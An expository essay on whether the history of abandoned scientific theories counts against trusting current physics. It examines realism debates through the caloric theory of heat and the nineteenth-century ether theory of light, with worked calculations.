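# How often scientific frameworks have been replaced, and whether fundamental physics is an exception

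## The question and the argument from past failures

Scientists have many times given up theories that had worked well for decades or even centuries. Historians and philosophers of science study how often this happens, what survives when it does, and whether the record gives any reason to expect that present theories will be given up too. Physicists today trust two theories above all others: the Standard Model, which describes the known elementary particles and every force between them except gravity, and general relativity, Albert Einstein's account of gravity as the curvature of space and time. Physicists in 1880 had a similar trust in Isaac Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, and for a similar reason, since those laws had passed nearly every test that astronomers could devise. Within fifty years physicists no longer regarded Newton's laws as fundamental. The question is whether physicists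 have better grounds for their trust today.

As the philosopher John Worrall recounts, Immanuel Kant assumed that Newton's physics was beyond doubt and asked only how such knowledge was possible. By the 1880s, however, many physicists had come to doubt that atoms moving under Newtonian forces could explain everything, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism*. The spectra of gases seemed to require atoms that vibrate, while measurements of specific heat seemed to require rigid ones. A physicist today who relies on the Standard Model but can also list its problems is in a fairly similar position to the physicists of the 1880s.

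In this report, a *framework* is a set of basic laws and claims about what exists, which scientists use to build models of particular systems. Newtonian mechanics is a framework, and astronomers have used it to build models of the solar system. *Fundamental physics* seeks the basic constituents and laws of nature. It currently consists of the Standard Model, general relativity and the search for whatever underlies them. A framework counts as *replaced* once scientists no longer accept it as the best account of its subject.

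A framework that has been replaced may be *limited*, *reinterpreted* or *discarded*. A limited framework is still accurate within a known range of conditions, but is no longer held to be true everywhere. Newton's law of gravitation is limited in this sense, because physicists can recover it from general relativity as a *limiting case*, the form that the newer theory takes when gravity is weak and bodies move slowly compared with light. When scientists reinterpret a framework, they keep its equations but change their view of what those equations describe. Augustin Fresnel took his laws for the strength of reflected light to describe motions in an ether, a medium filling all space. Physicists still use these laws, but now apply them to electromagnetic fields. When scientists discard a framework, they give up its central claims, including the existence of the things it named, as chemists did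 with phlogiston, the supposed substance of fire. One episode can involve more than one of these outcomes, as when physicists kept Fresnel's equations but discarded his ether.

### Scientific realism and the miracle argument

The argument from past failures targets *scientific realism*, the view that well-tested theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about things that nobody can observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* divides this view into three commitments: the world that science investigates exists independently of anyone's mind, theoretical claims are literally true or false, and the best of them amount to knowledge. An antirealist rejects at least one of these, but can still use the Standard Model every day and rely on all its predictions without believing in quarks. Most realists grant that any given theory might turn out badly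 wrong.

The main argument for realism comes from Hilary Putnam, who held that the success of science would be a miracle if any rival philosophy were true. In *What Is "Realism"?*, Putnam (1975) noted that calculations that mention electrons, curved space-time and DNA molecules correctly predict what people observe. He argued that this success is to be expected if such things exist and the theories describe them partly correctly, but has no explanation if they do not exist.

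Putnam also argued from the way theories succeed one another. The laws of Newton's theory follow "in the limit" from those of Einstein's, which makes sense if both theories describe the same gravitational field and Einstein's describes it better. Following the philosopher Richard Boyd, Putnam pointed out that scientists try to keep an old theory's mechanisms when they build a new one, though this is often the hardest way to fit the data. He added that this practice has led to discoveries, including those of Neptune and the positron, which would be hard to explain if the old theories were nowhere near the truth.

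Bas van Fraassen, the best-known antirealist of the period, thought the success needed no such explanation. Scientists drop theories that fail, so the ones that remain are successful, much as surviving organisms are well adapted. This explains why the theories in use are successful. It does less to explain why a particular theory keeps correctly predicting things no one had checked when scientists selected it, which is the kind of success realists care about most.

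### The "bankruptcy of science"

The historical objection is older than Putnam's argument. It reached a wide public in France in the 1890s, during a quarrel over the "bankruptcy of science" that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes. In 1889 the literary critic Ferdinand Brunetière had wondered whether the laws of natural selection might soon be forgotten like René Descartes's vortices, the whirlpools of matter that Descartes thought carried the planets. In 1893 the novelist Leo Tolstoy extended the doubt to science in general. He argued that unless the present century is an exception, "which is a supposition we have no right to make", some of what learned people now call science will look to their descendants as medieval scholasticism looks to us. In 1895 Brunetière declared science at least partly bankrupt.

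The physiologist Charles Richet and the chemist Marcelin Berthelot replied that scientists had never promised to reveal the inner nature of things. Scientists described phenomena and the laws connecting them, and those descriptions had accumulated steadily while explanations were replaced. This defence concedes most of what a realist wants to keep. Richet also argued that past pessimism about science had proved wrong. In 1823 two chemists had declared it almost certain that no one would ever isolate the colouring matter of the blood, but forty years later others had isolated haemoglobin and analysed it. That is a good answer to someone who thinks a question can never be settled, but Tolstoy's complaint was about questions that people wrongly believed they had already settled.

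Henri Poincaré held that the relations expressed in a theory's equations outlive the theory. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, a defender of atoms, went further in 1901. Some of his colleagues wanted to keep the equations of physics and drop the hypotheses behind them, arguing that history shows hypotheses to be insecure. Boltzmann replied that if history counts against hypotheses, it also counts against equations, and that his colleagues had needed atomic assumptions to construct theirs. The dispute died down in the next decade, when work by Einstein and Jean Perrin on Brownian motion, the jitter of tiny particles in a liquid, persuaded most of the doubters that atoms exist. Berthelot had been among the opponents of atomism. Many careful people in the 1890s expected the atomic hypothesis to be abandoned as the vortices had been, but it became one of the most durable in science.

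### Putnam, Newton-Smith and Laudan

Philosophers took up the worry again in the 1970s. A scientific term *refers* if it picks out something in the world, so "electron" refers if there are electrons. Putnam imagined physicists coming to accept a theory on which electrons are no more real than phlogiston, and then the same thing happening to every generation's entities in turn. Eventually it would be irresistible to infer that, because no term used in the science of more than fifty years ago referred, no term in use now refers either. Putnam called this a "disastrous meta-induction" (an induction about the results of science, which themselves rest on induction). Philosophers usually cite it from his 1978 book, where the same passage appears.

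Putnam raised the induction as a danger that a good theory of reference should avert, but he did not believe its premise. His remedy was to give past scientists the benefit of the doubt. Nothing exactly fits Niels Bohr's early description of an electron, but some particles have the right charge and mass and do much of what Bohr thought electrons did, so it is reasonable to say that he was talking about those. Putnam had to deny phlogiston the same treatment, because if a term refers to whatever causes the phenomena that led people to introduce it, then nearly every term refers and the historical problem disappears by definition. The size of the problem therefore depends on how many past terms are like "electron" and how many are like "phlogiston", which can be settled only by studying the history.

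In *The Rationality of Science* (1981), William Newton-Smith wrote that there is inductive support for the claim that "any theory will be discovered to be false within, say 200 years", a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. "False" here means strictly false, so a theory that survives as an excellent approximation counts as false along with one that scientists abandoned outright. Newton-Smith was a realist too. He accepted this pessimistic induction but argued that it does little harm to realism, because science can get nearer the truth without reaching it. Newer theories predict better than older ones, and he thought this would be mystifying unless they captured more of the truth.

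In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Larry Laudan (1981) objected to this move on the grounds that no realist had defined "approximately true" well enough to show that approximately true theories would succeed. If it means having more true consequences than false ones, for example, every consequence tested so far could still be false. He also argued that a theory can fail even if the things it refers to exist, and succeed even if they don't. Eighteenth-century chemists had a theory of atoms, which do exist, but it worked so badly that most of them abandoned it, while nineteenth-century theories of the ether, which does not exist, worked extremely well. In support, he listed a dozen once-successful theories and guessed that such cases outnumber the lasting successes by six to one. His conclusion was more cautious than his reputation suggests. He denied that anyone had shown that realism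 explains the success of science, but he expressly left open that some form of realism might be right.

### Two forms of the argument

Later writers call all of this the *pessimistic meta-induction*, but the name covers two arguments with different conclusions. The inductive form is the one that Tolstoy and Newton-Smith had in mind:

1. Most theories that were successful in the past are false, judged by what scientists now accept.
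2. Present successful theories do not differ from past ones in any way that bears on their truth.
3. So most present successful theories are probably false as well.

Ruhmkorff, in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, credits Jarrett Leplin with spotting an awkwardness in the argument. Step 1 relies on present theories to show that past ones were false, but step 3 concludes that present theories are probably false. The usual repair is to assume, for the sake of argument, that most present theories are true, and then show that this assumption and the historical record together imply that most of them are not.

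The bigger requirement is that the past theories be a representative sample and that most theories really have been refuted. Fahrbach, in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, illustrates the second condition with 100 scientific fields, each with one accepted theory at a time. If every field has changed its theory three times, 300 of the 400 theories have been refuted, or three quarters. If only a third of the fields have changed theory, and only once, the share is a quarter. The lower figure supports only the conclusion that some present theories will fall, which a realist should still find uncomfortable because it does not identify which ones.

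A raw count of theory changes can also hide where they took place. *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies* (Saatsi 2005) discusses Marc Lange's example of a board of ten directors whose membership changed 240 times in ten years. A new member might expect to be out within months, but perhaps all 240 changes involved one seat and the other nine directors stayed throughout. Saatsi replies that the argument concerns whether theories are false, not when they will be replaced. That is a fair defence of the logic, but the distribution of the changes still matters a great deal for judging fundamental physics. If most of them happened there, the record is stronger evidence against the Standard Model than against the germ theory of disease.

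Ruhmkorff raises a further difficulty. Rival theories of one subject exclude each other, so refuting one of them ought to make the remaining candidates more likely, just as a detective who clears five suspects has better reason to suspect the sixth. Against this stands the possibility that the culprit was never on the list. He models the two effects with an urn that should hold 100 balls, one red (the true theory) and 99 white, with a 10 per cent chance that the red ball leaked out before anyone looked. After *i* white balls in a row, the probability that the red one is missing is

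0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − *i*/100)).

That comes to 11 per cent after ten draws, 18 per cent after fifty and 92 per cent after ninety-nine. With the same numbers, the chance that the next ball is the red one also rises, from about 1 per cent at the start to about 8 per cent at the end. A long run of failures can thus raise both the chance that the latest theory is true and the chance that scientists have never thought of the true one. Ruhmkorff himself doubts that the urn is a good model of science, since scientists do not start with a complete list of candidates, and the results depend on the initial guess about the leak.

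The other argument is closer to what Laudan wrote. It can be called the counterexample form, and Saatsi lays it out roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that success is a reliable sign of truth.
2. Then most present successful theories are true.
3. Then most past theories are false, because they conflict with present ones.
4. But many of those past theories were successful.
5. So success is not a reliable sign of truth.

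This form of the argument implies nothing about the future. As Saatsi remarks, its conclusion could hold even if all our present theories were likely to be true. It removes the realist's reason for thinking they are, and the natural result is agnosticism. It needs counterexamples rather than the fair sample that the inductive form needs, and how many depends on what the realist claimed. One is enough to refute the claim that all successful theories are approximately true, but it does little against the weaker claim that they usually are.

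Peter Lewis objected that even a long list of exceptions might prove little. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration of his point, one theory in fifty is true, every true theory succeeds, and 5 per cent of false theories succeed by luck. Out of 1,000 theories, 20 are then true and successful and 49 are false and successful. Most successful theories are false, yet success is an excellent test of truth, since it rules out 931 of the 980 false theories and none of the true ones. Saatsi answers that nobody can say what belongs in the pool of false and unsuccessful theories, such as whether it includes every proposal in every journal. Lewis's objection also weakens the miracle argument, because no one can infer that a successful theory is probably true without knowing how common true theories are to begin with.

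### What a case has to show

Both forms of the argument are only as strong as their historical cases. A case counts only if the old theory was genuinely successful and scientists now reject something central to it.

Laudan used a fairly low standard for success. A theory met it if it had worked well in a variety of contexts, explained a broad range of facts and led to confirmed predictions. He thought a very strict standard would leave realists with little success to explain. Most realists also require a mature field and a theory that was not devised to match data already in hand. The clearest sign of both is a *novel prediction*, a correct prediction of something the theory was not built to fit. When a theory agrees with facts that its makers used in constructing it, the agreement may show only that they were skilful. The medical theory of the four humours, which is on Laudan's list, does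 poorly by this standard, but the wave theory of light does well, even though it relied on the ether.

Scientists can also reject a theory in more than one way. They may decide that the thing it named does not exist, or that it exists but the theory was wrong about it. Laudan's example of the second is the assumption of late nineteenth-century chemists and physicists that matter can be neither created nor destroyed. Theories in the limited state are the contested ones. Laudan counts Newtonian mechanics as false but successful, while a realist will say that it was approximately true all along. Laudan replies that an earlier theory is a limiting case of a later one only if the later theory has a counterpart for everything in the earlier one, and that relativity has nothing corresponding to the density of the ether. Judging a whole framework is therefore of little use without saying which of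 its claims scientists abandoned and which they kept.

The remaining question is whether the rejected claim contributed to the success. Vickers (2013) examines the strategy of identifying the parts of a false theory that produced its predictions and checking whether those parts were approximately true. In later work he put the burden on the antirealist, who has to reconstruct how scientists derived a prediction and show that the derivation needed a false assumption. Kyle Stanford suspects that this strategy relies on hindsight, because people who already know which parts of a theory survived will tend to credit those parts with its success. The way to address that suspicion is to start from the original derivations, as the philosopher Stathis Psillos tried to do with the caloric theory, where the disputed assumption is that heat is a material substance.

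## The caloric theory of heat

In the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, most physicists and chemists thought that heat was a thin, weightless fluid and that a hot body contained more of it than a cold one. From 1787 French chemists called this fluid *caloric*. Scientists later rejected the theory, but it was a good one by the standards of its time, and even Psillos, who wanted to defend realism, counted it as mature and successful.

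The most influential version of the theory came from the chemist Antoine Lavoisier. *A frame-theoretic analysis of two rival conceptions of heat* (Votsis and Schurz, 2012) reports that he assumed that particles of caloric repel one another, that ordinary matter attracts them, and that they are never created or destroyed. In this theory, heat flows from hot bodies to cold ones until the two balance because caloric spreads from where it is crowded to where it is sparse. A heated body expands because the added caloric forces the body's particles apart.

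The theory also offered an explanation of *latent heat*, the heat that a substance absorbs when it melts or boils without getting warmer. The Scottish chemist Joseph Black had found that ice stays at the same temperature while it melts, however long that takes. A kilogram of water at 80°C, poured over a kilogram of ice at 0°C, melts nearly all the ice and leaves two kilograms of water at about 0°C. Since caloric could not have vanished, Black concluded that it had combined with the particles of water in a form that a thermometer does not register. The heat reappears when the water freezes. Votsis and Schurz consider this explanation ad hoc, because Black had no independent evidence that caloric combines with water and no account of how it does so.

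Morris shows in *Lavoisier and the Caloric Theory* that caloric was central to Lavoisier's chemistry. Lavoisier held that every gas is a compound of caloric with some other material. When charcoal burns, he thought, the material in oxygen gas joins the charcoal and releases its caloric, which makes the fire hot. Caloric, which was itself later discarded, thus helped to displace phlogiston, because chemists who traced the heat to the air had no need to suppose that fuels contain phlogiston.

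### The speed of sound

The theory's best success was in acoustics. Isaac Newton had calculated that sound travels through a gas at a speed equal to the square root of the pressure divided by the density. For air at 0°C and normal pressure this gives

√(101,300 Pa ÷ 1.293 kg/m³) ≈ 280 metres per second.

The measured speed of sound is 332 metres per second. The Victorian historian of science William Whewell wrote that the gap of about one-sixth between the calculated and measured speeds had perplexed Newton, and that it remained after Leonhard Euler and Joseph-Louis Lagrange had improved the mathematics. Newton tried to close the gap in the third edition of his *Principia* by allowing for the size of air particles, which raised his calculated speed from 979 to 1,142 feet per second. This correction was specious, according to Acoustics Today (2009).

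Newton's formula for the speed of sound assumes that air stays at the same temperature while a sound wave compresses it. Laplace, the French mathematician and astronomer, used the caloric theory to explain why the air warms instead. He argued that compression increases the repulsion inside the air in two ways. It brings the particles closer together, which Newton had taken into account, and it forces out latent caloric, which warms the air and makes it harder to compress. Sound travels faster through the stiffer air.

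To find out how much faster, Laplace needed the ratio of two quantities. One is the heat that warms a given mass of air by one degree when it is free to expand at constant pressure, and the other is the heat that does so when its volume is fixed. The first is larger. On the caloric theory this is because some of the caloric becomes latent as the air expands, and compression releases it again. The ratio for air is about 1.4, and Laplace proved that Newton's speed has to be multiplied by its square root:

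280 × √1.4 ≈ 280 × 1.18 ≈ 331 metres per second.

Laplace published the theorem in 1816. He first took the ratio from measurements by François Delaroche and Jacques Bérard, and later from more accurate ones by Joseph Gay-Lussac and Jean-Joseph Welter. Whewell reported that the result agreed very closely with the best earlier measurements of the speed of sound, and that more exact experiments then confirmed it. Although physicists had known about the discrepancy for more than a century, it is reasonable to count this as a novel prediction, because no one had designed the caloric theory to remove the discrepancy and the ratio came from experiments on heating gases.

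### Carnot's engine

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work an engine can get out of heat. He compared a steam engine to a water wheel. In his account, caloric drives the engine as it falls from the hot boiler to the cold condenser, and none of it is used up.

Carnot then imagined a perfect engine that could also run in reverse, using work to lift caloric from cold to hot. If another engine could get more work from the same fall of caloric, it could drive the perfect engine backwards, return all the caloric to the boiler and still have work to spare. That would be perpetual motion, which Carnot took to be impossible. So no engine can do better than a reversible one, and the most work that a given amount of heat can yield depends only on the two temperatures, not on whether the engine uses steam, air or anything else. In *Sadi Carnot, ‘Founder of the Second Law of Thermodynamics’*,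 Erlichson (1999) credits Carnot with founding the second law because of this result, although Carnot worked with the caloric theory.

### Rumford, Joule and Clausius

Evidence against caloric was already accumulating. In 1798 Benjamin Thompson, Count Rumford, who ran the arsenal in Munich, reported on the heat produced by boring cannon. He had horses turn a brass cylinder against a blunt borer under water, and after two and a half hours the water boiled. The friction produced heat for as long as the horses turned the cylinder. Rumford argued that an isolated body cannot supply a material substance without limit, so heat must be a kind of motion. Humphry Davy soon reported that he had melted ice by rubbing two pieces together.

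Few people changed their minds after Rumford's experiment. A defender of caloric could reply that friction releases latent caloric from the metal. As Votsis and Schurz point out, the rival theory, that heat is the motion of particles, was still too undeveloped to compete. Black had already complained that it could not explain latent heat. Most of the caloric theory's greatest successes, including Laplace's theorem and Carnot's analysis, came after the experiment.

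James Joule's measurements in the 1840s were harder to explain away. He let falling weights turn a paddle in a tank of water and measured how much the water warmed. By 1850 he had found that 772 foot-pounds of work warm a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit, within 1 per cent of the modern value. In metric terms, a one-kilogram weight would have to fall about 427 metres to warm a kilogram of water by one degree Celsius. Joule got much the same figure when he used mercury, iron or electric currents. If work can produce heat at a fixed rate, heat cannot be a conserved fluid.

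This was a problem for Carnot's admirers, most of all William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. Carnot's proof assumed that all the heat reaches the condenser, while Joule's results implied that the engine uses some of it up. In 1850 the German physicist Rudolf Clausius kept Carnot's conclusion but replaced that assumption with the rule that heat never passes from a colder body to a hotter one unless something else changes as well. If an engine could be more efficient than a reversible one, the two together could pump heat from cold to hot with no other effect, which would break the rule. Kelvin reached an equivalent result in 1851.

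Carnot would have said that if 100 units of heat leave an engine's 150°C boiler, all 100 reach its 30°C condenser. In the theory that Clausius and Kelvin built, at most 28 of those units become work and the rest reach the condenser.

Physicists thus discarded both the fluid and the conservation of heat about fifty years after Rumford's report. Energy is conserved instead, and heat is one form of it. The old conservation law still works in limited cases, such as mixing hot and cold water, where no appreciable work is done. Physicists kept latent heat, Laplace's formula and Carnot's limit on engines, but reinterpreted them. They attributed the warming of compressed air, for instance, to the work done in compressing it, which makes its molecules move faster.

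The change of vocabulary may make the break look cleaner than it was. Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, asks what people would now say if physicists had kept the word "caloric", and suggests that dropping a term can hide continuity between theories. Carnot thought caloric passed through a perfect engine undiminished, and heat divided by absolute temperature does. The engine above takes in 100/423 of this quantity and gives out 72/303, both about 0.24. Clausius named it entropy. Physicists now use heat and entropy for the two roles that caloric once filled.

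### Whether the successes depended on the fluid

Philip Kitcher and Psillos independently proposed *selective realism*, the strategy of believing only the parts of a theory that produced its success, in the early 1990s. Kitcher distinguished *working posits*, which scientists actually use in their explanations, from *presuppositional posits*, which apparently have to exist if the explanations are true but are not used in them. A selective realist can admit that caloric does not exist, provided that the theory's success did not depend on the fluid and that the parts it did depend on survived.

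Psillos argued in 1994 that this is what happened. His conclusion, as reproduced on PhilArchive, was that the laws of calorimetry (the measurement of heat), the laws of rapid compression and Carnot's theory were all independent of the assumption that heat is a material substance. He also thought that the scientists had been cautious about treating heat as a fluid. In their 1783 memoir on heat, Lavoisier and Laplace declined to choose between the view that heat is a fluid and the view that it is the motion of particles. They explained how to translate statements about free and combined heat into statements about moving particles.

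Chang (2002), in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, countered that the historical record shows beliefs about the properties of material caloric were central to the theory's successes. Laplace's paper on sound supports him, since its argument relies on the repulsion of caloric and the release of latent caloric. Long before Chang, Whewell wrote that Laplace's hypothesis depends entirely on heat being material, and cited André-Marie Ampère's remark that a vibration cannot have particles that repel one another.

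Chang seems right about how Laplace arrived at his formula, but it does not follow that the formula needs a fluid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a test that Vickers proposed for such cases. A successful prediction is no reason to believe a hypothesis that contributed only by implying a weaker claim, if the weaker claim would have been enough. The existence of caloric implies that sudden compression warms air by an amount that depends on the two specific heats. That weaker claim is true, and it gives a speed of sound of 331 metres per second without assuming a fluid. Vickers worries that one could keep weakening hypotheses until only the mathematics is left, which is roughly what structural realists recommend.

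Carnot's proof is a harder case because it relied on the conservation of heat, which is false, and not just on the idea that heat is material. It still passes the test, because Carnot's premises imply Clausius's rule that heat cannot flow from cold to hot without work, and that rule is enough to establish his conclusion. If heat could flow that way without work, an engine could let it flow back and produce work from nothing. But physicists took twenty-six years to replace the false premise, and they had Joule's measurements to help them identify it.

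Kyle Stanford's hindsight objection concerns this kind of dependence on later knowledge. Psillos answers that what made a theory successful and what survived of it are separate questions. A historian can work out what an old derivation relied on, and only afterwards ask whether those parts survived. This is a fair answer for Laplace's theorem, because a sceptical reader in 1820 could have noticed that the calculation required the heating but not the caloric fluid.

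The trouble is that the people best placed to notice often did not. Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, quotes Lavoisier in 1785, two years after the cautious memoir, saying that one can hardly think about the phenomena of heat "without admitting the existence of a special fluid". Stanford finds the same misplaced certainty in the biologist August Weismann, who insisted in 1892 that cells in different parts of the body must contain different hereditary material. If leading scientists misjudge which parts of their theories are indispensable, then selective realism gives no safe way to pick out the trustworthy parts of a current theory. (Stanford later built a broader argument on scientists' failure to conceive of alternatives.)

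Stanford thinks the neutrality of the 1783 memoir was tactical, since Lavoisier and Laplace wanted readers on either side to adopt their new methods of measurement and relied on the fluid later in the same work. Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, argues that ordinary standards of historical scholarship can settle how Black and Lavoisier regarded the fluid, against those who think each side will write whatever history supports its position. In Lavoisier's case, at least, the 1785 passage makes it hard to maintain that he was undecided.

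Vickers thinks that to answer the argument from history, realists need only show that a particular false assumption was inessential, without saying which assumptions deserve belief. By that standard, the caloric theory is no longer a counterexample to selective realism, though it remains one to the simpler view that a theory's predictive success shows that the things it names exist. The standard also gives little help in deciding what to believe now. A physicist in 1830 who trusted only the parts of the theory that its successes depended on would very likely have kept the false assumption that heat is conserved, which everyone used in calorimetry and Carnot had used in his proof.

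## The ether theory of light

Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that a medium called the ether carried light as air carries sound, and they held this belief until the early twentieth century. They had better evidence for the ether than anyone had had for caloric.

The wave theory of light seemed to require a material medium. Around 1800 the English physician Thomas Young showed that light from two openings produces bright and dark bands, as waves do when they reinforce or cancel each other, and every wave then known was a motion of some material. Poincaré gave another reason in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902). Light from a distant star takes years to reach us. During that time it must be somewhere between the star and the Earth, and it seemed that something material had to support it. Without a medium, the state of a photographic plate tonight would depend directly on what a star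 was doing years ago, whereas in ordinary mechanics a system's state depends only on its state a moment earlier.

### Fresnel's successes

In 1818 the French engineer Augustin Fresnel entered a competition on diffraction, the bending of light around obstacles, held by the Academy of Sciences in Paris. He treated every point of an advancing wave as a source of new small waves and added up their effects. Siméon Denis Poisson, a judge who believed that light consists of particles, worked out that on Fresnel's theory the centre of the shadow of a small round disc should be as bright as if the disc were not there, which he thought absurd. It should be bright because all points on the disc's edge are equally far from the centre of the shadow, so waves passing the edge arrive there in step. François Arago, another judge, tested this with a disc about two millimetres wide and saw the bright spot.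 Fresnel won the prize in 1819. An astronomer had seen such a spot a century earlier, but Fresnel did not know of it, so it still counts as a novel prediction.

Experiments on polarised light soon persuaded Fresnel that light waves vibrate across the direction of travel and not along it, as sound waves do. In 1823 he derived laws for how much light a transparent surface reflects. For light that vibrates parallel to the surface, the law is

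r = −sin(θ₁ − θ₂) / sin(θ₁ + θ₂).

Here r is the amplitude (the height) of the reflected wave divided by that of the incoming wave, θ₁ is the angle between the incoming ray and a line perpendicular to the surface, and θ₂ is the corresponding angle for the ray inside the glass. The minus sign means that a crest comes back as a trough. When light strikes the glass head-on, both angles shrink to zero and their ratio approaches the refractive index n, the factor by which light travels more slowly in glass than in air. The formula becomes

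r = −(n − 1) / (n + 1) = −0.5 / 2.5 = −0.2

for glass of index 1.5. Brightness depends on the square of the amplitude, so the surface reflects 0.04, or 4 per cent, of the light. At an angle of 45 degrees the same law gives about 9 per cent.

### The same equation in Maxwell's theory

In the 1860s the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell concluded that light is a wave of electric and magnetic fields. Fresnel's law survived this change. To see why, consider light that strikes the glass head-on, where the incoming wave has amplitude 1 and the wave that enters the glass has amplitude t.

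Fresnel assumed that the ether on the two sides of the surface moves together, so 1 + r = t. He took the ether to be n² times denser in glass than in air. Light moves n times more slowly in glass, so a wave of given amplitude carries n times as much energy per second there as in air. He also assumed that no energy is lost, so 1 − r² = nt². Dividing the second equation by the first gives 1 − r = nt.

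In Maxwell's theory r and t are ratios of electric fields. The electric field along the surface must be the same on both sides, so again 1 + r = t. The magnetic field must match too, and in glass it is n times as strong for a given electric field, so 1 − r = nt. Fresnel had the same two equations, so the solution is the same. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz derived the ratios for all angles from Maxwell's theory in his 1875 doctoral thesis.

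Maxwell and his followers kept the ether because they thought the fields were states of it. In 1893 Lord Kelvin still celebrated "one ether for light, heat, electricity, magnetism", a remark quoted in the historical introduction to *The Principle of Relativity*.

### The search for the Earth's motion

From early on, the ether was hard to reconcile with the motion of the planets. Waves that vibrate sideways, as light does, need a solid to carry them, and the speed of light meant that this solid had to be very rigid, yet the planets move through it without slowing down. Young had supposed that the ether passes through matter "as freely perhaps as the wind passes through a grove of trees" (quoted in Janssen and Stachel, 2004, *The Optics and Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*). He was trying to explain aberration, the slight tilt that astronomers must give a telescope because the Earth is moving,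 and the simplest explanation required an ether that the Earth does not disturb.

If light is a wave in an ether, the Earth's motion through the ether ought to affect experiments with light, but nobody could find the effect. Fresnel proposed in 1818 that moving transparent materials drag light along with a fraction 1 − 1/n² of their own speed, where n is the refractive index, which is just enough to hide the effect. For water, with an index of 1.33, the fraction is about 43 per cent. Hippolyte Fizeau confirmed the formula in 1851 by sending light through flowing water. Fresnel's explanation, that matter carries some ether with it, was harder to defend, because the refractive index differs from colour to colour and a block of glass would have to carry a different amount of ether for each one.

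Fresnel's formula accounted only for the absence of effects proportional to the Earth's speed divided by the speed of light, about 1 in 10,000. An effect proportional to the square of that ratio, 1 in 100 million, should still have existed. The American physicist Albert Michelson looked for it in 1881 and found nothing, but a mistake in his analysis had doubled the expected effect, and his apparatus was barely sensitive enough to detect the correct value.

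He tried again in 1887 with the chemist Edward Morley. As Michelson and Morley, in *On the Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether*, describe, they split a beam of light in two, sent the halves along perpendicular paths to mirrors and back, and brought them together to form interference fringes, a pattern of bright and dark bands. A swimmer who goes up a river and back takes longer than one who swims the same distance across and back. In the same way, light travelling along the direction of the Earth's motion should take slightly longer than light travelling across it. Turning the apparatus through a right angle would exchange the two paths and shift the fringes by

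2D × v²/c²,

where D is the length of each path in wavelengths, v is the Earth's speed and c is the speed of light. Repeated reflections gave a path of about 11 metres, or 20 million wavelengths of yellow light, so the expected shift was 2 × 20,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.4 of the distance between fringes.

Michelson and Morley mounted the apparatus on a stone slab 1.5 metres square that floated on mercury, so that they could turn it without bending it. It turned once every six minutes, and they read the fringes' position at sixteen points in each turn, at noon and in the evening on several days in July. The shift was certainly less than a twentieth of what they expected and probably less than a fortieth. They inferred that the Earth moves past the nearby ether at less than a quarter of its orbital speed. Because there was a small chance that the motion of the whole solar system had cancelled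 the Earth's, they planned to repeat the experiment every three months to rule this out.

Michelson and Morley thought they had refuted Fresnel's explanation of aberration, but they did not conclude that there was no ether. George Stokes had proposed an alternative, in which the Earth drags the nearby ether along with it, but Lorentz had argued in 1886 that Stokes's assumptions contradicted each other.

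### Lorentz and Einstein

Lorentz kept an ether that never moves. In 1892 he derived Fresnel's fraction from the action of the ether on charged particles in matter, without assuming that matter drags the ether. He still had to explain Michelson and Morley's result, and in the same year he asked the physicist Lord Rayleigh whether everyone had overlooked some point in the theory of the experiment. He then proposed that motion through the ether changes the shape of solid bodies, as the Irish physicist George FitzGerald had in 1889. A shrinkage of about five parts in a billion along the direction of motion, or roughly 6 centimetres for the whole Earth, would be enough. Brown points out in *The origins of length contraction* that Lorentz at first allowed a family of distortions, not just a pure shortening, all of which would have explained the result.

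By 1899 Lorentz had found that forces, masses and the rates of processes would also have to change with speed through the ether. Poincaré complained that the absence of the larger effect had one explanation and the absence of the smaller had another. He remarked that hypotheses "are what we lack the least". He expected a single explanation to show that the cancellation was exact, so that no experiment could ever reveal motion through the ether.

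In *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*, Einstein (1905) noted that a magnet and a coil produce the same current whichever of them moves, although the accepted theory explained the two cases differently. He assumed that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion and that light in empty space always has the same speed, and he derived length contraction from these assumptions. He called the ether "superfluous" because his theory did not need a state of absolute rest.

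Einstein's paper did not refute Lorentz's ether. As Janssen and Stachel explain, Lorentz's formulas for lengths, masses and forces are the same as Einstein's, except that Lorentz used speed relative to the ether and Einstein used speed relative to the observer. Physicists dropped the ether because it no longer helped to explain anything. They did so 87 years after Fresnel's prize essay and 18 years after the experiment that textbooks now present as decisive. Lorentz continued to believe in an ether until he died in 1928.

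### Poincaré's reply and structural realism

Poincaré cited Fresnel's theory in reply to those who spoke of the bankruptcy of science. He first made this argument at a congress in Paris in 1900, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and repeated it in his book. He pointed out that Fresnel's equations still predict what light does, even though the public sees only "ruins piled upon ruins". He thought the equations still worked because they express true relations between real things. Physicists had once called one of those things motion and now called it electric current, but he held that these were only names for images of objects that nature will always hide from us. He also cited theories of dispersion (the separation of light into colours), in which physicists had all reached the same equations from very different assumptions.

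Three years before Einstein's paper, in a later chapter of *Science and Hypothesis*, Poincaré predicted that the ether would some day be "thrown aside as useless". He also would not rule out that belief in electrons might be eclipsed, which was too cautious. Someone who trusts only the relations in a theory has no reason to expect electrons to last longer than the ether.

In 1989 John Worrall turned Poincaré's reply into what he called *structural realism*, the view that we should believe what successful theories imply about the structure of the world, as expressed in their equations, but not what they imply about the nature of the things that have this structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) explains why he thought this offered "the best of both worlds". The loss of the ether does not count against the view, which never required belief in the ether,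 and the success of Fresnel's theory is not a miracle, because its equations were right.

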